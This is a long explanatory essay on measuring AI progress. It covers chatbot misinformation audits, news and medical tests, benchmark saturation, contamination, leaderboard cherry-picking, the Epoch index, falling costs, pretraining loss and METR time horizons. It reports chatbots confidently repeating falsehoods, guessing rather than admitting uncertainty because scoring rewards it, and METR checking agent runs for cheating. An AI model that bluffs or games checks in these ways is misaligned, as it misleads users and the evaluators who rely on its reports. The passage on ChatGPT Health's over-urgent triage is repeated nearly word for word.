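NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which adds false answers and missing answers together. That rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The company's headline used false answers alone, which nearly doubled. Both calculations are correct, so whether chatbots got better depends on how bad it is to get no answer.

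The table also shows how noisy the series is. The false-claim rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year, though the July audit covered eleven chatbots instead of ten. The fail rate had dropped from 40% in June to 25% in July. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes June's high rate to a run of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Each audit uses only ten new claims, so a few unusually hard ones can change the average a lot.

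Figures for a single chatbot are noisier still, because each rests on 30 answers. The Decoder reports that Claude and Gemini had the lowest false-claim rates in August 2025, at 10% (three answers) and 16.67% (five answers). Perplexity's decline is too large to dismiss as noise, since it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The rate was higher than in August 2024, when chatbots declined to answer nearly a third of the prompts, but it has shown no clear trend since mid-2025. It might stay flat even if chatbots improved, because the claims are always new and some of the people spreading them are trying to fool chatbots. NewsGuard says that Russian disinformation networks plant material for chatbots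 to find when they search the web.

### Why models guess

A hallucination usually means a false claim that a chatbot makes up and states with confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models encourages hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to pick the ones that guess when unsure. The EBU cites this argument to explain why the chatbots it tested so rarely expressed doubt, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions.

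Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how sure it should be before it answers, and setting a matching penalty. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect this from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and would score better by declining.

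OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the newer model is slightly worse, but it made about a third as many errors. In NewsGuard's audits, by contrast, chatbots declined to answer less often and made more errors.

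The difference suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. NewsGuard attributes the disappearance of refusals to web search, because a chatbot that can look up today's news no longer has to say that its training data is out of date. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers changed their products to answer more prompts, making them more useful for some questions and more likely to spread falsehoods on others. A company can train a model to admit that it doesn't know an obscure date of birth and still sell a product that answers every question about the news.

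### News audits in 2026

Chatbots can now find and report ordinary news quite well. In February 2026 Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of Stanford University tested six of them on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives scores of 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 95.0% for Grok 4. Each question had five options, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), so guessing would earn 20%. The best score is nearly 95% of the way from there to a perfect score.

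Scores dropped by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with about 90% for the other services. When a chatbot couldn't find the Hindi article, it tended to answer from an English page on a similar subject. For example, one gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 10%, a figure from an English-language trade site, instead of the 7% in the BBC Hindi article. Over 70% of all the errors came from failing to find the right page or using a different one. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always read it correctly.

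The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and Zou changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The scores of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The models that flagged the most mistakes did not always give the most correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged fewer but often answered correctly anyway.

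Suzgun and Zou call the main result a meaningful improvement over the results of earlier tests on current news. There probably was an improvement, but the earlier tests used different questions, so nobody can say how large it was.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the American public radio network ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The team wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story and put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. It also put them to search engines, a comparison that most of the other tests lack. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion.

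The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it did none of those three things, and a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and most of the summaries Microsoft Bing produced failed to debunk the story.

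This test is lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A search page passes if it has one good link, even if the user never clicks it, and a chatbot avoids complete failure if its answer includes a caution, even near the end. When Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, its answer presented the story as a genuine magazine report and contained no expression of doubt until the sixth paragraph. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. This is a fair objection to the failure rate, but it matters less for the comparison with search engines, which were tested on the same questions.

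The debunk rate was about 75% in both NewsGuard's July 2025 test and NPR's July 2026 test. But NPR left out the malicious prompts, tested fewer chatbots and used a stricter definition of a debunk, so we can't tell from these two rates whether chatbots got better or worse. Developers have also released newer models since July 2026.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. They repeated the questions daily because a chatbot can give different answers on different days, which a single round of testing would miss. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but they did present old figures as current and describe rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied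 everywhere. The charity plans further reports in the series over the next year.

### Summaries of research

Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than earlier ones in one much-cited study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that claimed more than the source did, such as by changing "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

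The study also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if people overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries, the models would do so in about 35% of theirs.

The finding counts against any claim that every kind of accuracy improves with each new model, but it concerns one specific fault and covers only models available by early 2025. A sweeping sentence in a summary isn't necessarily false, since many drugs that help patients in a trial also help patients outside it. Repeating the test with current models would show whether the decline has continued.

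### Medical advice, with and without a person

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written medical scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to deal with a scenario as if it had happened to them at home. Some used one of the three models, and others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

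Enthusiasts can quote the first figure and sceptics the second, but neither figure compares the chatbot with what people would otherwise use. People without a chatbot did better, naming a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Participants also had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Guessing would score 20%, the models alone scored 56.3%, and people scored about 43% with or without a chatbot.

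In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below 95%, largely because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. When a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants barely improved on this when choosing among them, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were relevant.

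Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised emergency care. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested resting in a dark room.

The study is strong evidence that a high score on a medical test doesn't guarantee useful advice. Even simulated patients, played by a language model, got better results than the real participants. The study is weak evidence about progress because it was a single experiment with models from 2024. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind it, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that it would be hard to improve. If so, later gains would have to come from how chatbots handle the conversation, for example by asking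 about symptoms a person has left out.

Tests of newer systems still find serious errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. More caution would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, so the high rates of both show that the service was poor at distinguishing emergencies from cases suited to home care.

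It also recommended overly urgent care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. More caution would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, so the service had trouble telling the cases apart.

The form of the question also affects these scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares two ways of presenting the same cases. In one, the model had to pick a single letter from four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first, and in the other it answered a more natural message. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6% in the first format and 70.1% in the second. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, scored 72.9% and 81.5%. The format alone can shift a score by as much as the BBC's measure of accuracy improved between its two rounds. Comparing two triage studies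 that ask their questions differently therefore can't show whether chatbots are getting better.

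## Whether benchmark gains reflect real improvement

The most direct way to measure progress is to give older and newer systems the same test. On most benchmarks that researchers have used for several years, the best scores have climbed from not far above guessing to near the maximum. Sceptics reply that scores can climb without the systems getting better, and researchers have documented several ways this happens. These problems make individual scores less trustworthy, but they explain only part of the rise. The price of reaching a fixed score has also fallen a great deal, and models have become much better at predicting text they haven't seen. Both of these measures depend less on the choice of test.

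### The same tests, years apart

The table compares an early and a later score on each of six benchmarks. The last column gives chance-adjusted accuracy, which rescales scores so that random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Chance level | Chance-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.4% (2015) | 98.8% (2021) | 0.5% | 96%, then 99% |
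| Winograd-style questions | 58% (2016) | 90% (2019) | 45%, then 50% | 24%, then 80% |
| Eighth-grade science | 59% (2016) | 92% (2019) | 25% | 45%, then 89% |
| MMLU | 44% (2020) | 92% (2024) | 25% | 25%, then 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (2023) | 93% (2025) | 25% | 19%, then 91% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (2024) | 94% (2026) | about 0% | 2%, then 94% |

Researchers introduced MMLU, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath as older tests became too easy. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. Specialists wrote GPQA Diamond's 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions so that non-specialists would get most of them wrong, even with a search engine. FrontierMath requires exact answers to very hard maths problems, so guessing is very unlikely to work.

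The older comparisons are only approximate. Most of the pronoun problems in the 2016 contest came from published books, while the 2019 score is for 273 true Winograd schemas. The 2019 science exam left out questions that used diagrams. Researchers built or specially trained a separate system for each score in the first three rows, whereas the scores in the last three come from general-purpose language models. The table therefore doesn't show one of the decade's main changes, which is that a single system can now take all of these tests.

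Saturation hides progress once scores get this high. A 2024 check estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. A model that scores 92% therefore can't gain much more, however much it improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Researchers then switch to a harder test, which interrupts the record of progress. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU and about 39% on GPQA, so a chart that switched from one test to the other would show a sharp drop for the same model. Even specially written tests have this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

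### Joining the tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares AI models that were tested on different benchmarks, much as a school that changes its exam can still compare last year's pupils with this year's if some pupils sat both. Its framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and its statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing.

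Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large set of scores, without using release dates, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores.

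ECI scores have no meaning on their own, because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. However, the formula can convert them back into test scores. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 126.2, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 162.5. On WeirdML, a programming benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, the formula predicts a rise from 18% to 80% between those two models. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the predicted rise is from 2% to 97%. The steeper slope means ARC-AGI better separates models close to its difficulty, but it also saturates sooner.

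Epoch AI also calculates how fast the best score has risen. Models that don't reason at length before answering gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Since o1-mini appeared in September 2024, reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year.

In the plateau argument of August 2025, Marcus was right that GPT-5 was a small step. It scored three points more than Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, a gain equal to about twelve weeks of progress at the current rate. But GPT-5 scored nearly 24 points more than GPT-4, and ten months later Claude Fable 5 scored another 12 points higher. An earlier lull, between March 2023 and February 2024, was real but attracted less attention. The best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in that time, far less than the margin of error.

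The speed-up is not equally clear on every measure. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on several and found none in an index built from WeirdML V2. Models kept improving on that benchmark at the old pace, and a single straight line fitted the index's whole history best. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. This fits Newport's later view that progress has been fastest where developers concentrated their training.

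The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, which were then the best. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Perhaps large-scale training in reasoning gave each company a single boost, at different times. If so, the best models of 2026 are improving about twice as fast as those of 2023, and there is no reason to expect the rate to keep doubling.

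The ECI cannot settle the argument about the whole decade, because Epoch AI's trend analysis starts in 2023 and the index has no figure for the film-subtitle chatbot or the science contest of 2015. It also has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. If companies have trained their models on the questions in all of those benchmarks, the combined score will be inflated too.

### Phantom progress

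Some fields of AI have reported years of gains that disappeared when somebody made a fair comparison. An article on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes four cases:

- Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT examined 81 methods of pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by cutting connections it doesn't need. They found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years.
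- A 2019 review of the algorithms behind search engines concluded that the best results dated from 2009.
- Researchers reproduced seven neural-network systems for recommending films and the like. Six of them failed to beat much simpler, older methods once the researchers had tuned those properly. The study called this "phantom progress".
- Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University compared a dozen training objectives for finding similar images and found that accuracy had not improved since 2006.

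The usual cause is unequal tuning. A researcher spends weeks adjusting the settings of a new method, then finds that it beats an old one that nobody has adjusted for the task. If researchers tune the old method just as carefully, the gap shrinks or disappears.

The pruning result is weaker than the others. Blalock's group found that the published papers rarely compared methods in the same way, and his supervisor, John Guttag, thought this might explain the apparent stagnation. The lack of clear evidence of progress over ten years may reflect either a lack of improvement or inadequate measurement.

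Better training also accounts for some of the ImageNet gains that seem to come from new designs. In 2021 Ross Wightman and colleagues used modern methods to retrain the 50-layer version of the 2015 residual network. Its first guess at the category was originally correct about 75% of the time, and retraining raised that to 80.4%. The best systems of 2021 reached about 90%, so better training of the same design closed about a third of the gap. Much of the rest came from larger networks and more images rather than new ideas.

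This is a strong objection to claims about who deserves credit for progress, but a weak one to the claim that the systems improved. If the question is what AI can do, better training recipes, more data and faster chips all count as improvements. Phantom progress could explain the rise in general-purpose systems only if someone could tune a 2016 method until it scored 90% on MMLU. That year's science contest came close to testing this, since 170 teams spent four months tuning their systems for one exam and none reached 60%.

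Uneven comparisons matter more between models released a few months apart than between those released years apart. A company can give its new model more attempts per question, more time to reason or better tools than the older one had. These advantages alone may explain a gain of two or three points, but they could not enable GPT-3 to solve FrontierMath.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

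Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions, so some contamination is almost unavoidable. A contaminated model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out.

Contamination could in principle explain even very large gains. A model that would score 39% on GPQA Diamond without contamination could reach 93% by memorizing the answers to about 89% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. This is conceivable because the benchmark has only 198 questions, which have been public since 2023. Researchers can check for this by testing models on new questions of the same kind.

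In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested existing ImageNet systems on new photographs, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, so the published scores had overstated how well these systems would do on new pictures. But the systems ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old photographs generally came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had spent the decade merely fitting their systems to the old test, the newest systems should have lost the most accuracy.

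In a similar study of language models in 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote roughly a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models showed signs of having been fitted to the old ones, but many of the leading models scored about the same on both. Memorisation had therefore raised scores, much more for some developers than for others, but it couldn't account for most of the models' correct answers.

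Tests that are new every year provide further evidence. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had posted solutions before the contest. Claude also could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed until Alpöge and Claude produced one in November 2026.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, which protects them from accidental leaks. However, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld some. Sceptics therefore have reason to give OpenAI's own scores less weight than scores on the problems the company hasn't seen.

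The best-known benchmark affected by contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. A model reads a fault report and changes the program, and the repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, having found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct repairs.

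Remembered repairs raise the score and tests that reject good work lower it, so the best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, might be too high or too low as a measure of how often a model could repair unfamiliar software of the same kind. These faults do not invalidate the earlier gains, since faulty tests were there from the start and would have lowered every model's score. But they do make the last few percentage points, on which companies based many of their announcements, very weak evidence of improvement.

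### Publishing the best of many tries

Companies choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

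Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises a score even if the versions are all equally good, because each rating contains some luck. With 27 equally good versions, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 points, a company gains about 20 points without improving anything.

When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the version that Meta promoted in second place on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download did far worse. On the ECI, the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, while the best model at the time scored 144.6. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have been badly misled about how good Meta's released model was, at least for a few days.

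Selective reporting distorts a long trend less than a single ranking. It inflates each new score, but if companies were about as selective last year, last year's scores were inflated by a similar amount. Selective reporting could create a trend only if companies became more selective every year. Epoch AI also limits the effect on its index by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they suit the developer. It acknowledges that developers can still optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to do so more aggressively.

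### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people say it measures. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which was meant to test common sense, turned out to lack construct validity.

In 2025 Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and a large group of colleagues published a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that many were presented as measures of something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a two-point difference is real or, if it is, which ability it reflects.

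In software, a benchmark score can differ widely from the skill it is meant to measure. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected about half of them. Passing the tests shows that a program works in the cases somebody thought to check, but maintainers also want code they will be able to read later.

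The ECI has the same limitation on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its work. A high ECI score shows that a model does well on many benchmarks, but these evidently leave out something an employer would want.

This objection limits what higher scores can prove, but the improvement is still real. A model that goes from 39% to 93% on fresh science questions has become much better at answering science questions, even if it would still do a scientist's work poorly. The same standard applies to the sceptics' tests, such as the one on published marketing hypotheses.

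### The price of a fixed score

Researchers can still measure progress on a saturated benchmark by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures this for five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. It finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold in a year.

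In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for maths. It fell fastest just after the score first became possible, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

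Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that put the annual fall at between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Another study put it at 24.5-fold on one maths test and 3.2-fold on a second. The fall itself is not in doubt, but a single figure such as 13-fold implies too much precision.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors may be paying for part of the fall in price, since AI companies lose money. Subsidies may well explain some of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. If OpenAI had sold o3-mini at cost and Luna at a tenth of its cost, the fall in cost would still be more than 70-fold.

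Contamination is a more serious problem for this measure, because a small, cheap model that had memorised GPQA would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. It is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because Luna also has a higher ECI, which combines many benchmarks, than o3-mini (156 compared with 141).

Another reader distinguished the price of an answer from the price of finished work, which includes retries, checking and a person who takes responsibility for the result. The price of finished work has probably fallen much more slowly. Still, the fall in the price of an answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has barely improved since 2023. Developers have learned to get the same answers for far less money, and a table of top scores doesn't show that kind of progress.

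### Predicting text the model has never seen

Researchers can measure how well a large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text they kept out of its training data. The test needs no questions, options or answer key.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also known as log-perplexity. For the sentence "I really like chocolate", a researcher gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this figure over every token in the text. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

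*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this measure for the company's models on code from OpenAI's own software and argues that it is key to understanding progress in AI. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

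The step from 37% to 40%, though it looks small, was the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Newport thought obvious without a bar chart. The later step is about twice as large. However, nobody can tell in advance from the scale which abilities a model will have. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

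Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. The writers who said in August 2025 that pre-training had stalled were therefore right about OpenAI, but wrong to infer that only modest gains would follow, because GPT-5.2's ECI was 27 points above GPT-4's. Most of that gain must have come from post-training and from letting models reason before they answer, methods that Newport compared to tuning a family saloon.

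Pre-training then began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

Few models lie on the steep part of the line, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum, offers a simple explanation for the steepness. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the seven-fold speed-up comes from one company catching up, and the rate will drop once it has. More data points would show whether this is true.

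The measurements may also be inaccurate. OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the company's method. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make the newer models look worse than they were and exaggerate the flat stretch. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would also predict that code better without being more capable in general.

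Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar curve of loss falling over time for Anthropic's models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much loss misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this result also holds for the leading companies' models, roughly half of the progress on benchmarks would have occurred without any improvement in prediction.

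The benchmark indices do not show a speed-up in 2026 to match the faster fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed METR note that might explain the gap, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone confirms this, the faster fall in loss is good evidence that pre-training has not reached a limit, but much weaker evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

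OpenAI's graph also doesn't fully settle the older bet on scaling, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That graph would show whether each increase in scale still brings as much improvement as it used to, or whether OpenAI simply used far more computing power.

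## From timed test tasks to real work

A manager can't tell from a benchmark score or a prediction loss which jobs a model could take over. METR's time horizon comes closer, because it measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can finish would take skilled humans. By this measure, the best models went from tasks of about two seconds in 2019 to tasks of about a working week in late 2026. AI companies' own staff have had much less success with the tasks they give to models. But success on those tasks is also rising fast, so sceptics have a better case about how good AI is at real work than about how quickly it is improving.

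### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, METR would count it as a two-hour task. A model attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.

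The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

P is the chance that the model finishes a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, t/H is 1 and P is 50%.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's first published horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. For P to be 80% at 25 minutes, (25/137)^k must equal 0.25, so k is about 0.81. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only for tasks of about 30 seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

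The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Task length also predicts success only on average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so an employer who knew only that a job took two hours would have little idea whether GPT-5 could do it.

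### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
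| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figure from Cotra. The figures between them come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the worked example because the new tasks raised METR's estimate by 55%. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's report on METR's November 2026 update.

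If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about sixteen times in the seven and a half years after GPT-2. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. By January 2026, with newer models added, its estimate on the original tasks was 196 days, with a margin of error from 162 to 223. According to Faisal, the November 2026 figure was 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

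Not all of the difference is a real speed-up. The January revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 largely by changing the tasks, because older models did worse on the new set and some recent ones did better. The doubling time also depends on the period measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a horizon of eight hours possible by that August, and when no model had reached it, he took that as a sign that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, on METR's central estimate.

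Cotra had put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2026 at only one in five. METR measured a horizon of a working week, right at that threshold, though on a different set of tasks from the one she had in mind.

### How much the hours mean

The longest horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks, and the November update added longer tasks partly for that reason.

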